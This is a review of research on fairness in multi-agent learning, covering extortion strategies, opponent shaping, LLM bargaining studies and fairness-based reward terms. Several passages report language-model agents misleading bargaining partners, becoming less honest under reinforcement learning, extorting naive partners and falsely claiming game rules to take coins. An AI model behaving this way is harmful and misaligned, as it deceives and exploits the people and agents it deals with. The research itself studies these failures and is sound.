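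This strategy is a clear example of competence without fairness. A gives B a good reason to comply, but on terms that B would never accept from an equal. The strategy is closely related to reciprocity. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out that it becomes tit for tat when the ratio is 1 instead of 3. An agent rewarded only for its own gains has no reason to choose a ratio of 1 if it can get 3.

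The partner can stop extortion. If A and B both use the three-to-one strategy, each one's gain must be three times the other's, which is possible only if neither gains anything. Extortioners do badly against each other and are unstable in evolving populations, according to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that opponents who refuse to give in can foster reciprocal fairness.

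Trained agents have learned extortion without anyone programming it. LOLA accounts for only one update ahead, so Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treated each whole game as a single move in a longer game, during which the partner keeps learning. They believe their method was the first to learn Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports similar policies in a grid world where two agents collect coloured coins.

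*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied shaping to language models. Two copies of a small Gemma model, trained independently on the prisoner's dilemma, each ended up earning 1.00 a round. The researchers then turned one copy into a shaper by updating it only after its partner had gone through several updates, so that its reward covered the partner's whole course of learning. The shaper averaged 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, cut back to a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating. Unlike B in the example above, which gained by complying, this partner earned far less than the 1 a round it could have secured by always defecting.

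### Bargaining for profit

These games have no haggling and leave little or no room for lies. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) studied both in *Used Car Salesbots?*. In their experiments, a buyer and a seller negotiate over something cheap, such as a bag of rice. Each has a reservation price, the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. If the seller's is $1 and the buyer's is $2, there is a surplus of $1 to divide, and a price of $1.50 divides it equally. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and name a price at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In some experiments both sides know both reservation prices, in others only one side does, and in the rest each side knows only its own and the range the other's could fall in.

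Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each played against itself. When only one side knew both prices, it usually misled the other. GPT-5.2 judged honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against the speaker's own interest). The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. One Claude seller with a reservation price of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint for trust.

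The models were willing to mislead but had little skill at profiting from it. Standard theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, but with all five models the uninformed side did better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts, an uninformed buyer took 70 per cent of the surplus and an uninformed seller 68 per cent. The uninformed agent did not know the other side's limit and opened with an extreme offer, which was beyond that limit in about two thirds of the games. It then made concessions, but its opening offer was so extreme that it still took the larger share. The informed agent knew that a deal was available and conceded more to get it.

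The honesty scores depend somewhat on the judge. GLM 5.2, a model from another company, ranked the experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 but differed on what counted as misleading and what counted as lying. One of the researchers rated twenty games without seeing the models' scores and was harsher, on average, than any of the model judges.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. It had no term for honesty or dishonesty. Before training, the model's honesty score was about 2, which means withholding information without lying. When they trained only the buyer, the price fell by about 45 per cent of the surplus and the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. When they trained only the seller, the price rose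 by 35 per cent of the surplus with GRPO and 47 per cent with CISPO, and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively.

The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price, so an untrained buyer that had kept 63 per cent of the surplus against the original seller lost money on its average purchase. The CISPO seller's success rate also fell by 28 percentage points, because it lost many deals. When the researchers blocked messages, the CISPO buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so the advantage had come mostly from what the buyer said. The CISPO seller relied on extreme prices and closed very few deals without messages to soften them.

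In another experiment, a single model learned to buy and sell by playing against itself. A higher price helps such a model as a seller and hurts it equally as a buyer, so it can raise its average reward only by closing more deals. Yet in most conditions prices moved towards the seller rather than settling at the midpoint, although the rules favour neither side, and fewer deals closed. With CISPO, when the seller did not know the buyer's limit, total welfare fell from 0.900 of the available surplus to 0.831, as the seller gained about 0.15 and the buyer lost about 0.22. The welfare loss reached 0.14 when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. The seller also became less honest.

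The drift resembles what happens to independent learners in the prisoner's dilemma. Each update improves one side's result against the other side's current behavior, without accounting for what happens when the other side pushes harder too.

### Who gets the surplus

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a protocol closer to ordinary haggling. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then alternated for up to ten rounds, each knowing only its own reservation price. Five models played both roles against one another and against themselves, making 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The instructions told the models to maximise their own gain and advised them to open aggressively, so the tournament measured skill at hard bargaining.

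OpenAI's o3 did best, taking an average of 77 per cent of the surplus as a seller and 47 per cent as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then came down fast enough to close 96 per cent of the sales that could benefit both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and kept 24 per cent of the surplus, or 12 per cent when it faced o3. When no price could benefit both sides, o3 as a buyer still got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss 11.5 per cent of the time. The division of the surplus depended on bargaining skill and on the seller's advantage in naming the first price, neither of which makes an agent more deserving of a larger share.

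The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning that rewarded them for well-formed actions, consistent offers and their own share of the surplus. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus when it reached a deal as a buyer.

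| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |

Imitation made the model a much harder bargainer, and reinforcement learning undid the change. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reward, which gave the model nothing for surplus if it walked away or agreed to a loss, but something for almost any other deal. Reinforcement learning therefore pushed the models towards closing deals. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97 per cent of the mutually beneficial deals before training, 49 per cent after imitation and 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. Its final share of the surplus was 40 per cent, about where it had started. The reward gave it no reason to care what the buyer received, even though it may look like a more accommodating seller.

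It is less clear why a reward for surplus share made the Qwen3-8B sellers in *Used Car Salesbots?* so much more aggressive, since they also got nothing without a deal. Part of the reason may be that they trained against an untrained 8-billion-parameter model that often conceded, whereas Bergemann and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a stronger bargainer, as the opponent.

### Where cooperation did emerge

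In both bargaining studies, each negotiation was independent of the others, so nobody could repay good or bad treatment later. Rewarding agents only for their own gains has had better results in repeated games with partners that respond to the agents' behavior.

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for large models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result. Ordinary training reinforces A's action at step t in proportion to its advantage for A, written aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

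aₜ + βγbₜ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏaₖ,

where bₜ is the advantage for B, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. If A has been doing well, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help B. If A has been doing badly, training reinforces actions that hurt B. B's advantage appears in the formula only because B is likely to repeat whatever has paid off for it, which affects A's later rewards.

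The resulting agents mostly cooperated with copies of themselves, punished greedy partners and resumed cooperation when the partner did, although two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play. The researchers also trained ordinary learners, rewarded only for their own payoffs, against partners that no longer changed. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the learner became exploitative. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so that it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The same kind of learner became cooperative against an Advantage Alignment agent, which, unlike GPT-OSS-120B, punished greed.

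Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that learners came to cooperate with one another without any special shaping term. The learners played half their games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with another learner and half with simple fixed strategies drawn at random. They weren't told whom they were facing, so they had to work out their partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the learners whom they were facing, the learners ended up defecting against each other.

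Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. They stopped training an agent that had learned to adapt within a game, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, which adapted to pressure by giving in. They then trained two such extortioners against each other. Two players with the three-to-one strategy above, unable to change it, would be stuck in mutual defection, but these agents could still adapt, and each pushed the other towards cooperation.

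Their cooperation looks much like a modus vivendi, because it depends on the balance of power. The new agent extorted the frozen agent, which had less power because it could not learn to resist from one game to the next. Unconditional cooperators have even less power, since they never retaliate. When Advantage Alignment agents divided hats, books and balls with them, the agents scored 134 on average and the cooperators 103. When the agents played copies of themselves, each scored about 110.

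In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated with a program that always cooperates, though they could have exploited it. This may be a kind of restraint, but the agents had trained only against current and earlier versions of themselves, so they may never have discovered that exploitation would work.

Rewarding agents only for their own gains has produced skilled reciprocators as well as extortioners and misleading salesmen. It has not reliably produced agents that treat a partner well when the partner cannot retaliate. Garcia Segura and colleagues got their shaper to cooperate with a naive partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff.

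## Can fairness be written into the reward?

Garcia Segura and colleagues got agents to cooperate by changing the game's payoffs. Designers more often keep the game as it is and add a term to each agent's reward that depends on how the other agents are doing. An agent trained on such a reward may give something up for a partner who cannot retaliate, because the sacrifice raises its own reward. Several rewards of this kind do get agents to share. But each one builds in somebody's view of a fair outcome, and an agent can learn to produce that outcome without learning to offer fair terms or keep them.

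### Envy and guilt as numbers

The best-known term comes from economics. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, tried to explain why people share in the ultimatum game but compete ruthlessly in some markets. They proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and called this inequity aversion. If A receives x_A and B receives x_B, A's utility is

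U_A = x_A − α · max(x_B − x_A, 0) − β · max(x_A − x_B, 0).

The first term is A's own payoff. The second subtracts α for every unit by which A is behind B, and the third subtracts β for every unit by which A is ahead. Researchers often call α the envy weight and β the guilt weight, though the formula doesn't imply that an agent feels either. In larger groups, A compares itself with each of the others and averages the penalties. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also kept β below 1, since someone with a guilt weight of 1 would be willing to throw away a unit to reduce their lead.

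Suppose A holds eight of the ten units and B holds two. A's utility is 8 − 6β, where β is its guilt weight, while an equal split would give it 5, so A prefers the equal split once β exceeds 0.5. Each unit A gives B lowers A's own payoff by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so every transfer changes A's utility by 2β − 1 until the two hold equal amounts. A therefore keeps all eight units if β is 0.4 and gives B three if β is 0.6.

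Envy matters when B can refuse. Suppose A offers B s units out of ten in the ultimatum game, and B's envy weight is 1. Accepting is worth s − (10 − 2s), or 3s − 10, and refusing is worth 0, so B rejects anything below 3.33. In general, B's minimum is a fraction α/(1 + 2α) of the total, which is always less than half. A proposer who knows this minimum and has a guilt weight below 0.5 offers exactly the minimum. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the total. In their model, either the proposer's guilt or the responder's envy can explain such offers.

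The same preferences, with the same weights, can also produce fair behaviour in one setting and not in another. Fehr and Schmidt analysed a market in which several sellers each offer a share of the gains to a single buyer, who can accept only the best offer. They proved that competition drives the sellers to offer the buyer everything, however much they dislike inequality. Someone will come out ahead whatever a seller does, so each seller would rather win the sale than lose it. Under some conditions, one selfish player can likewise lead a group of inequity-averse players to contribute nothing to a public good.

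### From payoff tables to learning agents

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave these preferences to reinforcement learners. In a video game, players earn rewards at different moments, so comparing them step by step would mean little. The researchers compared running totals instead:

e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t).

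Here r_j(t) is player j's reward at step t, and γλ is a number below 1 that makes older rewards count less in each player's total. At every step, the agent receives its own reward minus envy and guilt penalties based on the gaps between these totals.

One apple therefore counts many times. If γλ is 0.95, a lead of one apple reduces the agent's reward by β now, by 0.95β at the next step and so on, for a total of 20β before discounting. This helps explain why Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight β of only 0.05, alongside an envy weight of 5.

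Groups of five agents trained in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a separate body of water. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and if the agents eat every apple in a patch, it never recovers. In both games, an agent can penalize another with a beam that subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

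Selfish learners did badly in both games, Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them cleaned consistently and the group harvested a lot, while envy didn't help. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy helped much more, even when just one agent in five had it, because that agent fined the others for overharvesting, though the group lost huge amounts to fines in the process. Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it.

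The guilt and envy penalties stopped helping when the researchers delayed them. Overharvesting benefits an agent at once but hurts it much later, and reinforcement learners are bad at connecting the act to the later harm. Without the delay, the penalties come at about the time the agent defects. So part of what looks like fairness in these games is a training aid that helps agents discover what is good for the group.

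Hughes and colleagues also ran simpler tests with two agents in separate rooms. Guilty agents pressed a button that sent their own apples to the other room, even though they could only lose by it. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, though they gained nothing from it. Rawls's reasonable person could object to unfair terms, but would have no grounds to destroy a partner's apples just because the partner started with more.

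In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the 2018 design with a newer training algorithm. In a harvesting game with seven agents, the inequity-averse agents either nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and the group finished with a total of −1,935. In Cleanup, a strong guilt weight led the agents to stop eating. An agent that had just eaten seemed far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner too.

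Inequity aversion worked much better in Cleanup when each agent estimated from its own experience how the others were doing and included a forecast of what they would earn next. Each of the five agents then took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. This group produced about 12 per cent less than the most productive group, in which each agent's reward rose with the others' average reward. In the most productive group, the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) makes a distinction that fits this result. Fairness concerns how a group divides its returns, and cooperation can raise the total without improving the division.

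### Rewarding balance and efficiency together

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote both aims into one formula. Let u_i be agent i's average reward so far and ū the average across the group. The fair-efficient reward is

(ū/c) / (ε + |u_i/ū − 1|),

where c is the most an agent can earn in one step and ε is a small number, 0.1 in the experiments, that prevents division by zero. The numerator rises when the group does well. The denominator grows as agent i moves away from the average in either direction. Jiang and Lu proved that if all the agents follow optimal policies for this reward over an unlimited period, they use the available resources fully and share them equally. If one agent were above the average, it could give something up for the others to use, and everyone's reward would rise.

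The formula gives somewhat odd scores to outcomes short of that optimum. Suppose two agents share a machine, and one uses it 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. With c at 1, each scores 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. If each used it half the time, each would score 5. But if each uses it only 10 per cent of the time and it is otherwise idle, each scores 1. The agent with the smaller share therefore scores higher with 10 per cent than with 20, provided its partner also drops to 10.

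Agents trained on the formula alone wasted a lot. Jiang and Lu therefore gave each agent a controller that pursues the fair-efficient reward by switching between several simpler policies, one of which pursues only the agent's own reward. They tested this on four agents sharing a resource that only one could occupy at a time. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of the agents' shares divided by their average.

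| Reward | Resource in use | Variation | Worst-off agent's share of time | Best-off agent's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gains only | 96% | 1.57 | 0% | 88% |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.69 | 4% | 35% |
| Fair-efficient, no controller | 57% | 0.22 | 10% | 18% |
| Fair-efficient, with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 18% | 28% |

The controller tended to choose the self-interested policy when its agent was below the average and the other policies when its agent was above it. In another game, ten agents chased ghosts, and each catch made an agent bigger and faster. Among selfish learners, the best agent caught about 202 ghosts and the worst caught one. With the fair-efficient reward and the controller, the best caught 94 and the worst caught 79. The total rose from 791 to 830 because ten medium-sized agents caught ghosts faster than one giant agent did.

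### Helping the worst-off

Rawls is also the source of the maximin principle, which ranks arrangements by how their worst-off members fare. He proposed it for the institutions of a society. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, turned it into a signal for individual agents, in a design called RAWL·E. After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group with what it was before:

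- +0.4 if the minimum rose
- 0 if it stayed the same
- −0.4 if it fell

In the experiments, an agent also lost 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else.

Four agents gathered berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. An agent's well-being was the number of days it could survive on its health and the berries it carried. In one scenario, short agents could reach only berries on the ground and tall agents only those in trees. In the other, each agent had its own garden plot, and some plots grew more than others.

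The comparison agents earned 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one to another agent. RAWL·E agents earned 0.8 for eating and 0.5 for throwing, plus 0.4 if the throw raised the minimum. They therefore earned 0.9 immediately for throwing a berry to the worst-off agent, more than for eating it. RAWL·E agents threw berries more often than the comparison agents. They learned, for example, to throw when they were healthy and had berries to spare while a neighbour was doing badly.

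In the garden scenario, average inequality in well-being fell from 0.20 to 0.10 on the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality. The lowest well-being rose from 7.18 to 10.82, and the total rose from 51.50 to 59.80. The number of berries the group ate rose only from 18.94 to 20.60, not a statistically significant change. The gains in well-being therefore came more from who held the berries than from how many the group ate.

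This is a favourable case for maximin, because the agents got their plots and their height by luck. But the signal does not account for the reciprocity that Rawls required. An agent gets the same bonus for helping a neighbour who never shares as for helping one who shares whenever it can.

### The logarithm of everyone's payoff

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, used logarithms instead. For two agents, A's objective is

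J_A = log V_A + w · log V_B,

where V_A and V_B are the agents' expected total rewards and w, between 0 and 1, is A's degree of altruism. A small gain adds more to the logarithm of a low payoff than to that of a high one, so a unit counts for more when it goes to whoever has less. If A could divide ten units as it liked, it would give B 10w/(1 + w). That is five units if w is 1 and 3.33 if w is 0.5. Its generosity varies smoothly with w, unlike that of Fehr and Schmidt's player, who jumps from giving nothing to giving half.

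Xu and colleagues worked out how much altruism it takes to sustain cooperation in a social dilemma. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. If B cooperates, A gets (1 + w) log R by cooperating too and log T + w log S by defecting. So A has no reason to defect if

w ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S).

Logarithms require positive payoffs, which adding 1 to every payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma provides. T is then 6, R is 4 and S is 1, and the threshold for w is about 0.29. An agent that added up the payoffs themselves rather than their logarithms would need a w of 0.67. But adding 10 instead of 1 raises the logarithmic threshold to about 0.55, even though the agents would gain and lose exactly as much as before by defecting. The designer's choice of a zero point therefore affects how altruistic an agent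 has to be to cooperate.

The condition makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection may be one too. With 1 added to each payoff and w at 0.5, an agent that faces a defector gets 1.04 by defecting and 0.90 by cooperating, so if two such agents start out defecting, neither gains by switching to cooperation alone.

The researchers then trained seven agents on Cleanup. When every agent gave full weight to the logarithms of the others' rewards, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. When every agent maximised the plain sum of rewards, the group ate about 40, and only two agents learned to harvest. The first group therefore did better even on the sum that the second was trained to maximise. Xu and colleagues attribute the second group's poor result to the weak connection between what an agent did and the shared reward it received. Setting w to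 0.7 worked even better than giving full weight. The researchers tested only this game, had no proof that learning converges, and noted that apples were not scarce enough to put the agents under much pressure.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which went online in July 2026, separated concern for others from concern for equality. Their utility for positive payoffs is

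u = (s · R_A^ρ + (1 − s) · R_B^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R_A and R_B are the agents' future returns, s is the weight A puts on its own, and ρ controls how much inequality matters. At ρ = 1 this is a plain weighted sum. As ρ approaches 0, it ranks outcomes as a weighted sum of logarithms would, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller of the two returns. The weighted sum, the logarithmic rule and maximin therefore all belong to one family.

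The researchers trained pairs of agents on a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. Inequity-averse pairs did so in two. Pairs that maximised their own rewards or the group's total never did; one agent cleaned and the other ate. Putting more weight on the partner's return generally increased the amount of cleaning. Lowering ρ spread the work and the apples more evenly without changing the amount of cleaning much.

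The settings that worked best in Cleanup were s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. An agent with these preferences, free to divide ten units, would keep only about 2.6, which is closer to self-sacrifice than to fairness. This may work well between two equally deferential agents, but a selfish partner would take the other 7.4. Wei and colleagues also observed that their agents tended not to punish free riders.

### When equal payoffs are the wrong target

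Fehr and Schmidt treated equality as the fair outcome because participants in a laboratory arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random. They thought that what people compare themselves with outside the laboratory was an empirical question. With equality as the standard, envy and guilt push A and B towards five units each on the ten-unit job, even if A works eight hours and B works two.

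Different needs raise a similar problem. In a factory game that Jiang and Lu designed, five agents collected gems to make parts, and some parts took three gems while others took two. Each finished product needed one part from every agent, so the right thing to equalise was the number of parts, not gems. Jiang and Lu gave the agents 1 for each part and only 0.01 for each gem, so equalising rewards came close to equalising parts. This choice allowed agents trained with the fair-efficient reward to complete 48 products, compared with 19 for selfish learners.

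A poor choice of fairness measure can reward betrayal. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes two prisoners, A and B. B has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are negative years in prison, with A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **A defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Without envy, B gains 1 by defecting against a cooperating A. With an envy weight of 1, B gets −11 by cooperating and −7 by defecting, so the gain from defecting grows to 4. If A has a guilt weight of 0.4 and B defects, A gets −3.8 by cooperating and −4 by defecting. A's guilt keeps it cooperating because B still serves the longer sentence.

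Demir and colleagues found similar behaviour in trained agents. In a version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, incurred heavy penalties and stopped moving. With a related method that also rewards equality, the low earners aimed their beams mainly at the high earners. This kept the high earners away from the apples and so narrowed the gap.

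The main remedy was to measure each agent's running total on a scale from the lowest to the highest value it had reached so far in the episode. A second change let designers give stronger social preferences to agents with more influence. Cooperation then emerged faster, and the targeted attacks in Harvest disappeared.

But rescaling builds in a particular view of fairness. In the ten-unit job where A has another buyer, Gauthier's split of seven units for A and three for B puts the two equally far up their own scales. Anyone who thinks A is merely lucky to have another buyer will object to this split. Each scale also depends on what the agent has experienced, so an agent that has never had more than a few apples can count as doing well when it has a few.

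Agents may also value the same thing differently. Mohamed and colleagues let two of their five Cleanup agents earn 2 per apple instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the rest, so they got about twice the return, whichever reward the group had trained on. Whether this counts as equal depends on the fairness rule, because all the agents got similar numbers of apples but two got twice the benefit.

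### A taste for equality and a promise

In all these studies, the designer decided what was fair before training began. The agents never had to find terms that a partner with a different view of fairness could accept, which is much of what Rawls asked of reasonable people. They also mostly met agents trained on the same reward. The single envious agent in Harvest is an exception, but it enforced its preference by fining the others.

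Fairness over time is also missing. Mohamed and colleagues used a game in which some agents must give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave through a door and earn a reward of ten. In every group that learned to open the door, including the inequity-averse one, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. The running totals restarted with each episode, so they did not count what an agent had given up in earlier ones. When the researchers added a record of past episodes, the agents shared the loss, but the group's return fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

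A more basic gap is that the formula ignores what the agents have agreed. Suppose B did more of the work on the ten-unit job, and the two agreed on three units for A and seven for B. The client pays A all ten. If A has a guilt weight of 0.6 and an envy weight of 1, it passes units to B until they have five each, then stops, because passing another would leave it with one unit less and also put it behind B. Its utility is 5 if it stops there and −1 if it pays the seven units it promised, so the preference that was supposed to make A fair gives it a reason to break a fair agreement. If they had agreed on seven for A and three for B, A would still pay five, two more than it owed.

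A defender of these methods could reply that a disposition is just a stable preference that guides conduct. People get their sense of fairness from evolution and upbringing, not by choice, and we still consider it real. On this view, an agent that sends its apples to someone who cannot reward or punish it is disposed to share, whatever reward formula its designers used.

The reply is right that a preference can belong to an agent even if a designer put it there. It also shows what reward design has added to self-interested training, since the agents that Hughes and colleagues trained with a guilt penalty gave things away even when they could get nothing in return. But the reply depends on the preference being stable, and there is little evidence that it is. Once training ends, the policy stays fixed and the penalties no longer correct it. It takes a separate test to find out whether the agent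 would still share with strangers or in a game it has never played, and these researchers mostly measured behaviour in the training game with the training partners.

Even a perfectly stable preference for equality would be wrong for the case in which A promised B seven units. A designer could add a penalty for breaking agreements, though one objection is that an agent would learn from it only how large the penalty is. The games in these studies could not have tested such a penalty, because the agents in them never make promises to each other.

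## Which terms are fair when the parties disagree about fairness?

Every reward in the previous section contained a standard of fairness that a designer chose before training. Two companies that train their agents separately may choose different standards, each with a good argument behind it. Their agents can then fail to agree on terms, even if both seek fair terms and would keep them.

### Four fair ways to divide the same gains

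Suppose A and B can run a joint project in several ways, some better for A and some better for B. If a is A's payoff and b is B's, their best options satisfy

b = 50 − a/2, where a is at most 60.

For each unit A gains, B loses half a unit. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. In economics, a bargaining solution is a rule that picks one division from all those the parties could agree on. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) lists four well-known bargaining solutions, and each picks a different division here.

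| Rule | What it does | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Maximises the two gains multiplied together | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get | 37.5 | 31.25 | 68.75 |
| Equal gains | Gives both parties the same | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| Greatest total | Maximises the two gains added together | 60 | 20 | 80 |

For the Nash solution, the product is a(50 − a/2), or 50a − a²/2, which is largest when a is 50. The mathematician John Nash defended the rule with axioms, which *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) sets out. They require that the solution waste nothing and not depend on which party we call A. It should also stay the same if we measure one party's payoff in different units, or if we remove options that the parties would not have chosen anyway. Only the Nash solution meets all of these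 conditions. It is also appealing in this example because neither party can argue that a move away from it would bring them a greater proportional gain than the other's loss. Moving from (50, 25) to (60, 20), for instance, would raise A's payoff by 20 per cent and cut B's by 20 per cent.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops the axiom about removed options. Suppose A could get at most 50 instead of 60. The Nash solution would still give A 50, its new maximum, while B would get only half of its own maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each party two thirds of its maximum, which is 33.3 for A. Its defenders think fairness depends partly on the most each party could have hoped to get, even if nobody expected to get it. With two parties, the solution picks the same division as Gauthier's concession rule, and it resembles the rescaling that Demir and colleagues used to compare unequal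 agents.

Someone who favours equal gains will reply that A has done nothing to deserve its higher maximum. Equal gains also make the worse-off party as well off as possible, which was the aim of the maximin rewards. The economist John Harsanyi developed a different argument, which supports the greatest total. Someone who didn't know whether they would be A or B, and had an equal chance of each, would expect 40 units under the greatest total, 37.5 under the Nash solution, 34.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 33.3 under equal gains. Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their own position, but he concluded that they would protect whoever ends up worst off, which here supports equal gains.

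The last two rules in the table, equal gains and greatest total, also require A's and B's payoffs to be comparable. If we measured B's payoff in units half as large, B's numbers would double and the best options would satisfy b = 100 − a. Equal gains would then give each party 50, which is 25 for B in the old units. Every efficient division would total 100, so the greatest-total rule would no longer favour any of them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still choose the same division as before.

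Most people seem to reject the greatest total benefit as the standard for a compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked online participants to choose among three proposals that would affect three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for every group, while another cut it by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third. The second proposal has the greater sum of gains, $203 against $153, but the first has the greater product. When the two rules favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the greater product. The judgments of language models, including GPT-4, differed from those of the participants. In this scenario, though, equal gains and maximin (making the smallest gain as large as possible) also favour the $51 proposal, so the preference for products over sums doesn't settle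 which standard is right.

All four rules are impartial, since none depends on who is A and who is B. But A does best under the greatest total and B under equal gains, so each can find an impartial rule that suits it. If A holds out for its Nash payoff of 50 and B holds out for the 33.3 it would get under equal gains, both get nothing, because giving A 50 leaves only 25 for B. A merely rational B that was sure A wouldn't move would accept 25 rather than get nothing.

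### Agents trained on different standards

Most experiments on cooperation between learned agents use social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, where it is obvious which outcome counts as cooperating. Stastny and colleagues contrast these with bargaining problems, where there are several efficient equilibria and the parties prefer different ones.

Some bargaining problems are easy to resolve. Suppose A and B want to go to a concert together. Bach is worth 3 to A and 2 to B, Stravinsky is worth 2 to A and 3 to B, and going alone is worth nothing to either. Tossing a coin treats them alike and wastes nothing. Now suppose Bach is worth 4 to A and 1 to B, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Bach gives the greatest total, Stravinsky is best for the worse-off party, and a coin toss, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, gives the greatest product. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between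 such principles normative disagreement. They think some demands have no principle behind them. If one concert gave A and B 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial rule would favour the second, and B would be unreasonable to insist on it.

The researchers tested how separately trained agents play together. Some agents learned with LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier. Others used a form of tit for tat designed for more complicated games. The tit-for-tat agents learned a cooperative policy that maximised whichever standard of fairness the researchers had chosen, and a punishing policy to use when the partner defected. Each agent played both with the partner it had trained with and with agents from other training runs. To avoid favouring one view of fairness, the researchers scored each result by the standard that gave it the highest score.

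In the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious cooperative outcome, agents from different training runs usually cooperated. In a repeated version of the unequal concert game and in a new coin game, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed. The temptation to defect can't explain the failures in the concert game, because nobody gains by going alone.

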